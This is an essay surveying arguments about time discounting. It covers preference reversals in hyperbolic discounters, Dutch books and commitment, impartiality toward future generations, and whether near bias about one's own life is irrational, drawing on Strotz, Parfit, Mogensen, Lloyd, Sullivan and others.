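Yudkowsky's example is an agent that pays a dollar in 2008 to ensure it gets option A in 2011 instead of option B in 2010, then pays another dollar in 2009 to switch back to B. We can add numbers by using D(t) = 1/(1 + t) and letting A be worth 15 units and B 11. In 2008 the agent values A at 15/4, or 3.75, and B at 11/3, or 3.67, so it prefers A by a twelfth of a unit. In 2009 it values A at 5 and B at 5.5, so it prefers B. If it would have received B anyway, and it values a dollar at less than a twelfth of a unit, it may spend two dollars and still get B.

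A dealer could do more damage with what economists call a Dutch book, a series of trades that each seem acceptable to the agent but together leave her worse off. Suppose a woman has 3 units of food for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. Her utility on each day is the logarithm of what she eats, and she gives every later day half the weight of the current one. A dealer offers to replace her supplies with 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46. She thinks this is just as good, so a tiny amount of extra food will persuade her to accept. When tomorrow comes, she will give the last day half the weight of the current one, and she will swap the remaining 1.46 and 1.46 for 1.84 and 0.92, which will then seem just as good. She ends up with 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92, which is less food on every day than she started with.

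The dealer's profit depends on having no competitors. If rivals offer one unit of food for one, the agent will first trade her way to 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and tomorrow she will trade back to 3, 2 and 1, losing nothing. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv 2007) proves that in a competitive equilibrium no consumer takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with. This holds even if she is wrong about her own future behaviour, as long as her preferences are additive across time. If each trade has a cost, trading away and back does make her poorer. An earlier version of the paper (Yariv and Laibson 2004) concludes that when trades are costly, Dutch books are plausible only if people are mistaken about what they will do later.

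Yudkowsky's agent makes the same mistake, as a commenter on the essay pointed out using backward induction (working out the last choice first). In 2009 the agent will choose B if it can, so the dollar it pays in 2008 buys nothing. An agent that knows this will keep the dollar and get B without paying anyone. If A had been the default, the agent would pay once, in 2009, but not twice.

Foresight doesn't remove the conflict between an agent's present and later preferences. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent can stop at once, for a result it now values at 8, or continue. If it continues, the best possible result is one it now values at 9, but its later self will choose one it now values at only 5. A naive agent continues, expecting 9, and gets 5. An agent that looks ahead stops and gets 8. A time-consistent agent with the same initial values would continue and get 9.

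To look ahead, the agent must also know exactly how its weights will change, and even then there may be several stable plans. The agent that waited forever could settle on collecting its reward at any odd-numbered step or at any even-numbered one. No later self has a reason to deviate from either plan, but the first self gets 1/2 under the odd plan and 2/3 under the even one. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to build agents with consistent discounting from the start.

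### Commitments, bargains and rewritten values

In 2008 the agent could also spend its dollar on a contract that it can't cancel in 2009, so that it pays once and gets A. Strotz opens his paper with Odysseus asking his crew to tie him up and to ignore him if he begs for release. He finds everyday examples of the same strategy in savings clubs that pay poor interest and in his own decision to take his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, likewise finds that hyperbolic consumers have a motive to restrict their own future choices. Strotz thinks people would commit themselves more often if they were less uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities. Odysseus knew what the Sirens would do to him, but someone who locks up her savings may need them for a reason she didn't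 foresee.

The commenter who used backward induction also suggested bargains between the successive selves, and Hanson proposed deals across generations, in which we invest for our descendants and they agree to remember and revere us. These deals are hard to enforce because the later party acts last, after it has received its share. There may also be no deal that both parties would accept. In 2009 Yudkowsky's agent would want at least half a unit of utility as compensation for sticking to A. If the agent in 2008 can provide this only by giving up half a unit itself, it would give up 1/2 for a total of 1/3, because it counts the half unit in 2009 as 1/4 and values getting A at another 1/12. A penalty for switching to B would sacrifice less utility, since the agent would never incur it if the threat worked.

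An agent that can rewrite its own values has a more thorough remedy, which is to fix the weight it gives each date. The previous section described an agent that would want to replace a moving cut-off with a fixed date, and the same reasoning applies to any curve that causes reversals. In 2008 the agent would permanently weight 2010 at 1/3 and 2011 at 1/4, fix the weights of all later years in the same way, and go on preferring A. It would then be time consistent, though it would still discount hyperbolically. If it had first been able to rewrite itself in 2009, it would have locked in B instead, so what it ends up valuing depends on when it happened to gain control over its values.

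A non-exponential discounter doesn't have to work against herself or pay twice for the same choice. She does have to live with a conflict between her present and later preferences that a consistent agent avoids, and she would change her values if she could. It is harder to say whether this makes her irrational. Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in such a conflict, as long as the person takes it into account when she plans. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that predictably changing one's mind is a strong sign of irrationality. In a 2020 reply to Caplan, the economists Rizzo and Whitman argue that people have competing desires to indulge and to delay, and that a reversal may be part of working out what they want or of learning that a plan is harder than they expected.

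That is a good defence of many real people, but it doesn't help the agent with the curve 1/(1 + t). She isn't learning anything or making up her mind, since she can calculate today exactly when her preference will reverse. She would do better to say, as Strotz does, that a person over time resembles a series of different people, each of whom can act sensibly by her own values. But this reply leaves her little reason to treat her present preferences as more authoritative than her later ones.

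### Consistency at any rate

Suppose we reject that defence and insist that a rational agent must be time consistent. If her weights depend only on distance, then D(t) = k^t by Strotz's theorem, but the proof does not determine k. It could be 0.95, as in Yudkowsky's examples, or 1, which is temporal neutrality. It could even be 1.05, which would make her care more about benefits the further away they are. Someone who discounted utility at 99% a year would hardly care about next summer, but she would never reverse a preference. Consistency therefore restricts the shape of an agent's discount curve but does not require her to stop discounting.

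Consistency makes Yudkowsky's other examples harder to avoid, because it pushes the discounter back towards the exponential curve that produced them. Jamison and Jamison, in *Characterizing the Amount and Speed of Discounting Procedures*, point out that an exponential can give noticeable weight to the far future only if it hardly discounts the near future. This is why economists who assess long-lived environmental and health projects increasingly propose rates that decline with time. A discounter who wants both a declining rate and consistency can tie her weights to calendar dates, as Lattimore and Hutter allow. But she then ranks people by when they live, as Yudkowsky complained, and can no longer say that her concern merely weakens with distance from the present.

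In the later forum discussion of the essay, one participant argued that its case for a zero discount rate confuses two principles of time invariance. He accepted the weak principle, that I should value a life one year away the same whether I am judging today or a hundred years from now. He rejected the strong principle, that today I should value a life in 101 years the same as a life next year.

A 5% exponential discounter satisfies the weak principle, since she gives a life one year away a weight of 0.95 in any century. She violates the strong principle, since today she gives the life in 101 years a weight of only about 0.0056. The weak principle does not by itself force discounting to be exponential, contrary to the participant's claim. It is Halevy's time invariance applied to lives, and an agent who always uses 1/(1 + t), with t measured from her present, satisfies it too. To derive the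 exponential form, he also needs time consistency.

The participant's main point still holds after the correction. The weak principle and time consistency together still allow any constant discount rate. Only the strong principle rules out a positive rate, because it states that equal lives have equal value now whenever people live them. This is temporal neutrality itself, so someone who doubts neutrality has no reason to accept the principle. The participant admitted that he hadn't yet given a reason for a positive rate either, beyond the mathematical problems that undiscounted utility causes over an infinite future.

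## Whether other people's welfare counts for less because it comes later

Consistency allows an agent any constant discount rate, so the case for a rate of zero needs another basis. When the benefits go to other people, philosophers usually appeal to impartiality. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Equal benefits to different people count equally unless some difference between the people or their situations is a reason to favour one of them.
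2. Living at an earlier date is not a reason of that kind.
3. So a benefit does not count for less just because the person who gets it lives later.

In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen uses the political philosopher Simon Caney's statement of the argument. Caney says that living later doesn't make people less deserving or their needs less pressing, and that it isn't the sort of fact that could lower their moral status.

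The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held that the time at which people live cannot affect the value of their happiness from an impartial point of view, and Ramsey's refusal to discount later enjoyments belongs to the same tradition. Nordhaus complained that Stern's neutrality "stems from the British utilitarian tradition". But John Rawls, perhaps the best-known critic of utilitarianism in the twentieth century, also found "no grounds for discounting future well-being on the basis of pure time preference", and Caney isn't a utilitarian either. Neither premise requires anyone to maximise total happiness.

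Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit's *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992) supports the premise about dates with an example that Cowen repeats in *Caring about the Distant Future* (2007). In it, you learn just after your twenty-first birthday that you will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted more dessert one evening. A discount rate of only 1% a year, applied over 2,000 years, reduces the weight of your death to about two billionths of its full value. At that rate, Cleopatra should have the dessert unless your death is more than about 540 million times as bad as her going without it.

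The victim would find it hard to believe that their death matters so little because of its date. But Cleopatra also kills someone for a trivial pleasure, and we might condemn that even if we allowed her to care more about her contemporaries. So the example counts more clearly against discounting the harm we do to later people than against discounting the help we give them.

### The justifications that Cowen and Parfit reject

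Derek Parfit called a mere difference in timing "in itself morally neutral". He knew of six arguments for discounting welfare in public decisions. His general answer was that remoteness in time corresponds only roughly to the facts that matter morally, so we should drop the discount rate and respond to those facts directly.

One argument for discounting appeals to democracy. Many people care less about the further future, so perhaps their government should too. But even if a government must do what its voters want, that doesn't make the voters right, and they are only some of the people its policies affect. Cowen imagines a trust fund that borrows against future generations' earnings and bids on today's policies for them. Future generations would surely get more than they do now, when they can't bid at all. Cowen admits that it is hard to say how much more, because we would need a discount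 rate to work out what their future wealth is worth today.

Two other arguments appeal to the uncertainty of later benefits and to the interest a dollar can earn. Both are reasons for derived discounting and leave δ at zero. Cowen also notes that risk doesn't always increase with time, since it may hardly grow beyond some forecasting horizon.

The argument that we should discount because later people will be richer is harder to dismiss. The term ηg in the Ramsey formula already accounts for richer people benefiting less from an extra dollar. Beard and Kaczmarek think equality gives a further reason to discount, because an egalitarian may care less about adding a unit of utility to the life of someone who already has a lot of utility. They put this concern into δ because they think η should measure only how much consumption benefits people, which is a question of fact.

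They illustrate the danger of using η for both purposes with an exchange between economists. Nordhaus treated η as a measure of aversion to inequality between generations. Stern and Chris Taylor replied that if η were 3, it would be worth taking money from a rich person to help someone a fifth as rich, even if over 99% of the money were lost in the transfer, because an extra dollar would do the poorer person 5³, or 125, times as much good. Stern and Taylor asked whether Nordhaus really wanted redistribution on that scale among people alive today.

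Parfit objected that some later people will be badly off, and that their welfare shouldn't count for less just because they have rich contemporaries. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that those rich contemporaries, rather than earlier people, should help them. A Victorian who made sacrifices for today's poor would have taken on a heavy burden, while a billionaire such as Jeff Bezos could do much more for them and still be extremely well off.

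That is a sensible view about who should help, but the later poor person's welfare still matters as much as anyone else's. If the later rich do nothing, we still have to ask whether we should help, and Beard and Kaczmarek admit that they haven't answered that question. They also accept that equality could support a negative discount rate if later generations were worse off than us. The discount therefore depends on how well off people are, and when they live is only a rough guide to that.

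Parfit's list also includes the argument that neutrality would demand too much saving from people alive now. If so, we could limit the sacrifice directly instead of discounting future welfare.

Cowen adds that impatience can't justify a discount between generations. It may explain why he wants his steak dinner now, but unborn people aren't waiting impatiently for anything, and medieval peasants gained nothing by being born before us. He also imagines astronauts who travel at nearly the speed of light and return millions of years from now, having barely aged. If welfare counted for less just because of its date, we would have little reason to give them enough fuel to land safely.

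### Ties that fade

If some of those astronauts were their own children, most people would feel a strong obligation to provide the fuel, whatever the landing date. The most promising argument on Parfit's list appeals to special relations between people, such as this one.

Mogensen says that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think that she has a higher moral status than other people or that everyone else should put her first. Philosophers call his reasons for favoring her agent-relative, because they depend on his relationship with her. Given such reasons, the argument from impartiality doesn't by itself show that we should all be temporally neutral. A benefit may count equally from an impartial point of view whenever it comes, even though particular people have reasons to care about some benefits more than others.

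Mogensen proposes "discounting for kinship". The next generation are our children, nephews and nieces, and ordinary morality allows us to favour them strongly. It allows us to favour our grandchildren too, but less strongly. Mogensen concludes that we may give each generation less weight than the one before. Parents may also have a duty to favour their children, so a version of this argument could imply that we must discount, not merely that we may.

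Mogensen leaves open how far kinship depends on biology. If concern followed genetic relatedness alone, it would halve with each generation, which implies a discount rate of about 2.3% a year for thirty-year generations. But it couldn't keep halving forever, because we presumably owe our remote descendants at least as much as we owe strangers. Parfit objected that a discount rate based on special relations would have to decline over time. Mogensen doesn't find this objection convincing, and a declining rate does seem to fit how family ties work.

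A more serious limitation is that each person's family includes only some of the people who will ever live. Kinship may explain why a man cares more about his daughter than about her grandchildren, but it gives him no reason to care more about a stranger born in 2050 than about one born in 2150. Mogensen answers by treating everyone now alive as a single group that makes decisions together. In the published version, which Beard and Kaczmarek quote, he writes that from the perspective of "the world community now" there are "no strangers, present or future".

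This could justify a discount in a worldwide agreement on climate change, but it would be much less useful to a charity or to one country's health ministry. Even for the world as a whole, Mogensen accepts that distance in the family tree is what matters, so his argument doesn't support a discount on time itself. The astronauts who return in millions of years would still be our children and would keep their full weight.

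Parfit thought that special relations make no moral difference when we inflict grave harms. Mogensen replies with the case of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Turning the trolley may be permissible, but the bystander would have a much stronger reason not to turn it if the one person were her own child.

This shows that kinship gives her child extra protection, but to justify her dessert Cleopatra would need to show that strangers have less protection than usual. Mogensen also points out that a major climate policy changes who is born, so within a few centuries there may be nobody alive who would have existed under a different policy. On some accounts, the policy can't harm those people, since it hasn't made them worse off than they would otherwise have been. This makes Parfit's objection harder to apply, but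 Mogensen doesn't conclude that their suffering is unimportant, so his reply doesn't give us a reason to discount.

Perhaps we owe more to people who already exist than to people who may never exist. Beard and Kaczmarek describe a case from the economist Partha Dasgupta, in which we can either save someone who will have fifty more happy years or let that person die and create someone new who will have fifty equally happy years. Many people think we should save the living person. On an extreme version of this view, only people now living matter, and the discount rate would be the rate at which they die, about 0.8% a year in 2021. But the welfare of a child who is five now would keep its full weight even eighty years from now, apart from the risk that she dies first. The welfare of a child born next year would count for nothing, because that child doesn't exist yet and not because the welfare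 comes later.

### Two missiles

In *Time discounting, consistency, and special obligations*, Harry Lloyd (2021) defends a time discount. He argues that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save, and that it sometimes requires us to save the smaller number. He imagines a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker with two missiles. In five days, one will kill the 5,000 people of Town One. In seventy years, the other will kill the 6,000 people then living in Town Two. She can deactivate only one. Many people with whom Lloyd has discussed the case think she should save Town One.

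Choosing Town One requires only a small discount, since a constant rate of 0.26% a year makes 6,000 lives in seventy years count for less than 5,000 now. People may also be responding to more than time, because they may think Town Two could still be evacuated in seventy years.

Lloyd also considers the economist Arthur Pigou's explanation of impatience about one's own life. Pigou thought that our "telescopic faculty" is defective, so we see our future pleasures as smaller than they are. Lloyd replies that strangers in seventy years are no harder to imagine than strangers today, especially if we suppose society will hardly change. He also cites one survey in which people who were more impatient for themselves were less inclined to discount benefits to society, and another that found no connection between private impatience and support for four future-oriented policies. So impatience probably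 doesn't explain the reaction to the missiles, but other biases might.

Lloyd's own explanation depends on what he calls an agent's region of moral concern, which contains every event the laws of physics allow her to influence from where she is now. It excludes the past and any event she could affect only by sending something faster than light. The woman in the bunker shares almost all of her region with someone in Town One five days from now. By the time Town Two is in danger, its residents will be unable to influence seventy years of events that she can affect now. Lloyd argues that people whose regions overlap more have a special relationship, comparable to friendship or common nationality, and that this strengthens the duty to save.

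The explanation doesn't commit him to helping people less when they are further away in space. If two people will be in danger at the same future moment, the woman's region overlaps equally with each of theirs, however far away they are.

But it isn't clear why sharing a set of possible duties should create a bond. Beard and Kaczmarek point out that people alive today might have owned slaves, and would then have owed reparations that later generations would not owe. They find it absurd that this merely possible shared guilt should increase what people alive today owe each other.

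The overlap is also hard to measure. Lloyd says he doesn't yet know how to define it, partly because spacetime may have no limit. The woman's region spreads in three dimensions at the speed of light, so if we ignore the expansion of the universe, its size grows with the fourth power of its duration. If we also count only the next billion years, starting seventy years later makes the region smaller by less than one part in three million. If a duty's strength were proportional to the overlap, this would be far too little to justify saving 5,000 people instead of 6,000, because the duty to the 6,000 would have to weaken by at least a sixth. Lloyd could say that duties weaken much faster than the overlap shrinks, but then the overlap wouldn't explain how much they weaken.

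His explanation also applies only to people who have moral duties themselves. An animal has no region of moral concern, so nearness in time can't strengthen our duty to save it. Lloyd accepts that his argument fits best with the view that we owe more to moral agents than to other beings.

He rejects an exponential curve, because it would eventually put saving one person today ahead of saving a billion people, and he thinks no distance in time could justify that. He prefers a curve that levels off above zero, because we have a general duty to save people even when we have no special relationship with them. To see how this works, let half of the duty be general and let the other half fade by 5% a year:

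D(t) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95^t

The 6,000 people in Town Two then count as about 3,080, so the woman should save Town One.

Such a curve produces the reversals described in the previous section. If the missiles were due to fire in 40 and 110 years, Town One would count as about 2,820 people and Town Two as about 3,010, so she should save Town Two. But about nine years later, her stronger duty would be to Town One, even though she had learned nothing new.

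Lloyd argues that even a moral saint could have duties that change in this way. He imagines a man who sets up a charitable foundation to support a museum of ancient Mesopotamia, because his wife is an archaeologist. An oracle tells him that she will die and that he will later marry a cancer researcher. Once he remarries, he will have a strong reason to spend the foundation's money on cancer research, but for now he has a reason to write a charter that prevents it.

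The man's duties change because he has a different wife, while the woman in the bunker has only waited. But if waiting brings her into a closer moral relationship with Town One, her duties have also changed for a reason. The objection from inconsistency therefore adds little once we have decided whether that relationship exists.

The general duty also keeps Lloyd's discount from making the far future unimportant. He cites an estimate by Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill that the expected number of future people is at least 10^15. Even if the curve levelled off at one thousandth, those people would count as much as 10^12 people today, more than a hundred times the number now alive.

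### What people say about saving future lives

Lloyd's reports of what people think about the missiles are informal, but Maureen Cropper and colleagues put similar questions to about 3,000 American households in surveys. They reported in 1994 that the median respondent considered saving one person today equivalent to saving six people in 25 years or 45 in 100 years. These answers imply discount rates of about 6.9% a year over 25 years and 3.7% a year over 100 years.

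Shane Frederick's 2003 study shows how much people's answers depend on the question they are asked. The results below are as Lloyd reports them, with the annual discount rate each answer would imply if people cared only about how many lives were saved and when.

| Question | Result | Implied annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| How does a death from pollution in 100 years compare with one next year? | 64% said "equally bad" | 0% |
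| How many lives saved in 100 years would match 100 lives saved this year? | Median answer 324 | About 1.2% |
| Is it better to save 100 lives now and 50 in 25 years, or 55 now and 105 in 25 years? | 54% chose 100 now and 50 later | At least 0.8% |
| Is it better to save 300 lives in this generation, or 100 in each of three generations? | 80% chose 100 in each | 0% or less |

Caney used the answers about pollution deaths and about the three generations to argue that people don't strongly favour discounting. Lloyd disputes both inferences. Someone can think two deaths are equally bad and still believe she has a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one, just as a mother can think a stranger's death would be as bad as her son's and still believe she has a stronger duty to save her son. In the question about three generations, people may have cared more about sharing the benefit fairly than about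 saving lives sooner.

Lloyd thinks Frederick's results, on balance, support discounting. He adds that the 54% chose a programme that was less equal and saved ten fewer lives. But the two periods differ by 50 lives under either programme, so the one they chose is only slightly less equal in proportion. Still, it is hard to explain why people who valued lives equally at all dates would choose to save 150 lives rather than 160.

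Respondents may not have believed that the later lives would really be saved, a possibility Frederick himself raised. He also suggested that people asked to choose between fewer lives now and more lives later can infer from the question that a reasonable person would discount the later ones. They may infer the same when asked for an exact number of future lives. Other researchers suspect a bias in the opposite direction, because respondents may exaggerate their concern for the long term to look good.

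These surveys don't provide a reliable value for δ. The median number of lives a century from now that respondents treated as equal to one life today ranges from 3.24 in Frederick's study to 45 in Cropper's, and either figure may partly reflect doubts about whether the later benefit will happen. The surveys do suggest that many people are somewhat inclined to save lives sooner, and Lloyd's argument relies on them only for that. They don't establish whether this inclination is morally correct.

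### Leaving the future to those who come next

One contributor to an online discussion suggested a discount of about 30% a generation, on the grounds that each generation looks after the next. He argued that people ten generations from now will have many predecessors who can provide for them, but the next generation has only us. His discount is exponential, at about 1.2% a year for thirty-year generations, so one person today counts as much as about 35 people ten generations later. Another participant warned that this might not be enough to make the future less important, since the number of conscious beings could grow by more than 35 times over the same period.

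Someone who cared equally about every generation could support a similar division of labour, because later people will often know more about what their children need. But the arrangement fails if only an early generation can prevent a problem. Suppose a government is burying dangerous waste in containers that could leak in 300 years and that nobody will be able to reach later. The people who choose the containers can't leave the problem to their successors, and a 30% discount would make them more careless.

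Beard and Kaczmarek develop a more careful version of this idea. Our actions affect later people but not earlier ones, so people in the present can get help only from each other, while later people can get help from both us and their own contemporaries. They compare this to a mining disaster in two shafts, A and B, connected by a tunnel that miners can use only to go from A to B. You are in shaft A and can help one trapped miner in either shaft. If everyone cared equally about all the trapped miners, those in B would receive care from both groups and those in A from only one. They think everyone should receive equal care, and that you should therefore care more about the miners in A.

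They are probably right that you should usually help in A, but we can explain this by the difference your help makes, without a discount. If the miners in B already have enough helpers, you will save nobody by going there. But if the people in B can't or won't help, those trapped there need you as much as those in A do.

Another of their cases depends on this. In shaft C, two miners can help and one needs rescuing. In shaft D, 200 can help and 100 need rescuing. Each helper can save one person. Beard and Kaczmarek think the duty to help is stronger in C, because a miner there who does nothing leaves the rescue to one other person, whereas a miner in D leaves it to 199. If each miner has a 90% chance of helping, that seems right. Someone who does nothing in C leaves a 10% chance that the trapped miner dies, but in D there will almost certainly be enough other rescuers. Now suppose each miner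 has only a 30% chance of helping. In C, one more rescuer has a 70% chance of making the difference. In D, only about 60 of the others will help, so one more rescuer is almost certain to save an additional life. The duty would then seem stronger in D. The number of future helpers can make our help more or less valuable, so it doesn't support a general discount on future welfare.

Beard and Kaczmarek's final argument concerns fairness to the people who have to help. A miner climbing out of a collapsed shaft may pass many trapped colleagues and be able to rescue them more easily than anyone on the surface could. They think it would be unfair to leave all the work to her just because it is easier for her. People alive now are in a similar position, because money invested early has longer to grow, so they can often help later people at a lower cost than those people could help themselves. Beard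 and Kaczmarek propose expecting present people to bear the cost only when the future benefits exceed that cost by more than the long-term interest rate.

The miner does have a reasonable complaint if others refuse to share the work, but an interest rate is a poor measure of it. Interest rates partly reflect expected growth, which Beard and Kaczmarek have already used in their argument from equality, so using them here risks counting growth twice. A limit on how much each generation must give up would address the complaint more directly. We could then treat a later death as just as bad as an earlier one, while accepting that people now alive need not do everything they could to prevent it.

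### Preferences that need no justification

The discounter may decide she doesn't need any of these arguments. On a view associated with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, we can use reason to work out how to get what we want, but not what to want for its own sake. If this is right, someone who cares less about people who live later has made no mistake in reasoning, even if she accepts trades that others find horrifying.

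However, the argument from impartiality concerns what we owe to other people, so a discounter can't answer it by describing her preferences. A racist's preferences can be consistent too. If Yudkowsky is right that a date matters as little as skin colour, the discounter makes the same kind of moral mistake as the racist.

She could reply that she doesn't care about morality. The argument might then fail to change what she does, but so would an argument against racism addressed to someone equally indifferent. If she instead denies that there are moral truths, she can't be morally mistaken, but she also can't claim that her discount rate is the right one for other people. If a minister simply cares less about people in 2100, that gives citizens who do care about them no reason to accept her policy.

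## Whether a person may care less about their own later life

If a minister discounts the welfare of people in 2100, those people suffer the consequences. But suppose a woman discounts only her own later pleasures and pains, and puts off having a tooth filled even though she knows the treatment will hurt more next year. Only she will be worse off, so the argument from impartiality between people doesn't apply to her. If she is making a mistake, it is a failure of prudence rather than morality.

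Philosophers call a person near-biased if they care more about their near future than their distant future. Timmerman (2020), in *Review of Time Biases*, gives the example of preferring a three-hour colonoscopy in eighteen months to a two-hour one today. Someone who cares only about the discomfort and its date must discount future discomfort by at least 24% a year to have this preference.

The philosopher Meghan Sullivan thinks near bias is irrational but admits to having it. In *Time Biases* (2014), she says doubt about the future doesn't explain her own case, since she delays dental work while feeling very confident that the pain will only get worse. Some people tell her that they have the opposite bias and like to save good things for later. She asks them whether they would pay $5 to receive a wonderful gift in five years instead of this month. Those who wouldn't probably just enjoy looking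 forward to things, which is itself a pleasure in the present.

### Equal concern for every part of a life

Sidgwick thought that a prudent person should care equally about all the parts of her life. He wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". He criticised Jeremy Bentham for treating nearness as a reason to give a pleasure more weight. In Sidgwick's view, nearness matters only because it makes the pleasure more certain.

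The philosopher David Brink argues in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (2010) that equal concern doesn't require equal treatment. A parent who cares equally about two children may spend more on the one with a disability. In the same way, he argues, a neutral person may spend more on the years in which she can get the most out of life. She may even save the good things for last if she thinks a life goes better when it improves, because she is then arranging the parts of her life for the sake of the whole.

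Sidgwick's demand is unusually popular. *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* points out that Rawls agreed with him about this, though he disagreed with him about many other things. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, observed that many people would reject self-interest as a guide when it conflicts with morality, but most of them would still accept that we shouldn't care less about our further future just because it is further away.

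An egoist asks why she should give up her own happiness for somebody else's. Sidgwick himself saw that someone who cares only about the present can likewise ask the egoist why she should give up a pleasure today for the sake of her future self. The egoist counts only benefits to herself but counts them equally whenever they come, and it isn't obvious why she should treat people and times so differently.

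Brink answers that people are compensated for sacrifices within their own lives. If I give up something so that I can have more later, I receive the benefit myself, whereas if I give it up so that a stranger can have more, I get nothing back unless he chooses to repay me. Robert Nozick and other critics of utilitarianism relied on the same contrast when they objected to imposing losses on some people for the greater benefit of others.

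But the woman who has her filling today may not be compensated by the comfort of the woman she will be next year. Brink replies that a momentary stage of a person doesn't last long enough to receive compensation, or even to act. Longer stages overlap, so one afternoon belongs to indefinitely many of them, and there is no definite answer about which one made the sacrifice. He compares the stages to the strands of a rope. We can pick out a strand, but the rope is the more obvious thing to talk about. And just as a government can act for a whole nation, the present self can act for the whole person.

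This is a good reason to say that the woman at the dentist next year will be the same woman. A near-biased person can agree and still care less about next year's pain than about today's. Compensation explains why it wouldn't be unfair to ask her to have the filling today, but it doesn't settle how much future benefit she must accept as a fair exchange for a present loss.

### Two arguments against near bias

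Sullivan gives two main arguments against near bias in her 2018 book, which is also called *Time Biases*. One concerns how a near-biased life turns out:

1. A rational agent always wants the rest of her life to be as good as it can be.
2. A near-biased agent will sometimes choose a smaller good now over a greater good later.
3. The rest of her life would be better if she chose the greater good.
4. So her near bias is irrational when she faces such a choice.

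Sullivan calls the opening premise the Success Principle, and the argument depends on it almost entirely. A near-biased woman can say that she wants her life to go well but also wants the good parts soon. Podgorski (2025) points out in *Rationality and Time Bias* that people who sacrifice some of their own good for others, or to create something beautiful, don't seem irrational. So the claim that a rational person must always prefer what is best for herself seems too strong. A weaker principle, that she must care somewhat about her own good, seems right, but most near-biased people satisfy it.

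Sullivan could answer that she means prudential rationality, which concerns only what we should want given our self-interest. Near bias is then irrational in this sense more or less by definition. Podgorski replies that we could equally invent "Monday-prudential rationality" for people with a special concern for Mondays, and nobody would feel bound by it. The comparison is a little unfair, because nearly everyone cares about their own good and almost nobody cares specially about Mondays. But a concern can be nearly universal without being the only rational one.

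Sullivan's other argument is about the reasons for a preference. *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases* (Latham and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes such arguments from "upshot arguments", which try to show that a bias can leave people worse off.

1. A prudentially rational agent's preferences don't respond to arbitrary differences.
2. An event's distance from the present is an arbitrary difference.
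3. A near-biased agent's preferences respond to it.
4. So near bias is irrational.

A difference is arbitrary, in Sullivan's sense, if it gives the agent no reason to prefer one thing to another. Someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla isn't being arbitrary, because her greater enjoyment of chocolate is a reason to prefer it. The near-biased woman has no similar reason to delay treating her tooth, because the later treatment will hurt more.

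A person who cares less about her later life can deny that she needs a reason. Hume claimed that he could "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" without being unreasonable, as long as he had no false beliefs and didn't choose ineffective means. Her preference for the near future involves neither mistake. Hume's view is a weak defence of discounting other people's welfare, but a much stronger one when the discounting harms only her.

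Podgorski shows that someone who cares less about her later life can defend this without accepting Hume's view that there are no reasons for or against ultimate preferences. She might accept that there are reasons for and against some of them, but hold that a preference is permissible as long as there is no reason against it. Or she might think that a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants. Wanting a pleasure soon then makes it better for her to have it soon, which gives her a reason for the preference.

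Sullivan describes the ban on arbitrary preferences as a basic requirement of consistency. Podgorski disagrees, and he seems to be right. Preferring apples to oranges for no reason is arbitrary but consistent, unlike preferring apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples. So anyone who uses the arbitrariness argument has to claim that a perfectly consistent person can still want the wrong things for herself.

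### The man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays

Parfit invented a character who makes this claim look plausible. The man cares in the ordinary way about all his future pleasures and pains, except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays, and when Tuesday comes he will mind the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit thought that drawing such an arbitrary line was the clearest kind of irrationality.

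*In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, by the philosopher Sharon Street, defends such an agent. According to a critical blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she distinguishes two ways of understanding him. In the first, his preferences change at midnight, so his earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict, and the earlier ones plot to make the Tuesday self suffer. We could then object to that conflict without saying whether his pattern of concern is irrational in itself.

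To test the pattern, we need someone whose preferences stay the same. Podgorski describes a man called Garfield, who especially hates being in pain on Mondays. Pain feels no different to him on Mondays, but he would choose an operation without anaesthetic next Tuesday over the same operation with anaesthetic next Monday. He is even relieved to learn that a forgotten, painful childhood accident happened on a Tuesday.

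Garfield never reverses a preference, so nobody can get him to pay twice for the same choice. He knows all the relevant facts, and he wants to have the preferences he has. If anything is wrong with him, it can only be what he wants. If the near-biased woman answers the arbitrariness argument by saying that ultimate preferences need no reasons, she must also accept the awkward conclusion that Garfield is not irrational.

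She could accept this. Garfield may seem deranged partly because it is so hard to imagine having his preferences. If we try, we probably imagine that Mondays upset him, which would give him an ordinary reason to avoid pain on them. Without the upset, he is lying awake through surgery so that the pain will fall on one day instead of another. Most people will be more confident that he has gone wrong than that Hume was right about preferences, so they can reasonably reject Hume's view.

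That alone doesn't show that near bias is irrational, because how far away an event is may be a better reason for a preference than which day of the week it falls on.

### Pain that is already over

Most people do think an event's position relative to the present can matter. In another of Parfit's cases, you wake up in hospital with no memory of the last few days. A nurse tells you that you either had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it tomorrow, after which you will forget it. She goes to check which. Nearly everyone hopes the surgery was yesterday, even though their life would then contain nine more hours of agony.

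This is future bias, which concerns the past and the future. It differs from near bias, which concerns two future dates. A woman who saves carefully for her old age could still hope that the ten hours were in the past. Most philosophers have criticised near bias but seen nothing wrong with future bias.

*Temporal Neutrality* (2007), a blog post defending temporal neutrality, explains how Parfit used the comparison to challenge that view. If a difference in timing alone can never matter rationally, the patient is wrong to feel relieved that the surgery is over. The near-biased woman can therefore ask why she may care whether a pain was yesterday or will be tomorrow, but may not care whether it will be tomorrow or next year.

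In *Against Time Bias*, Greene and Sullivan (2015) agree that we shouldn't accept one bias and reject the other. But they conclude that anyone who rejects near bias should reject future bias too.

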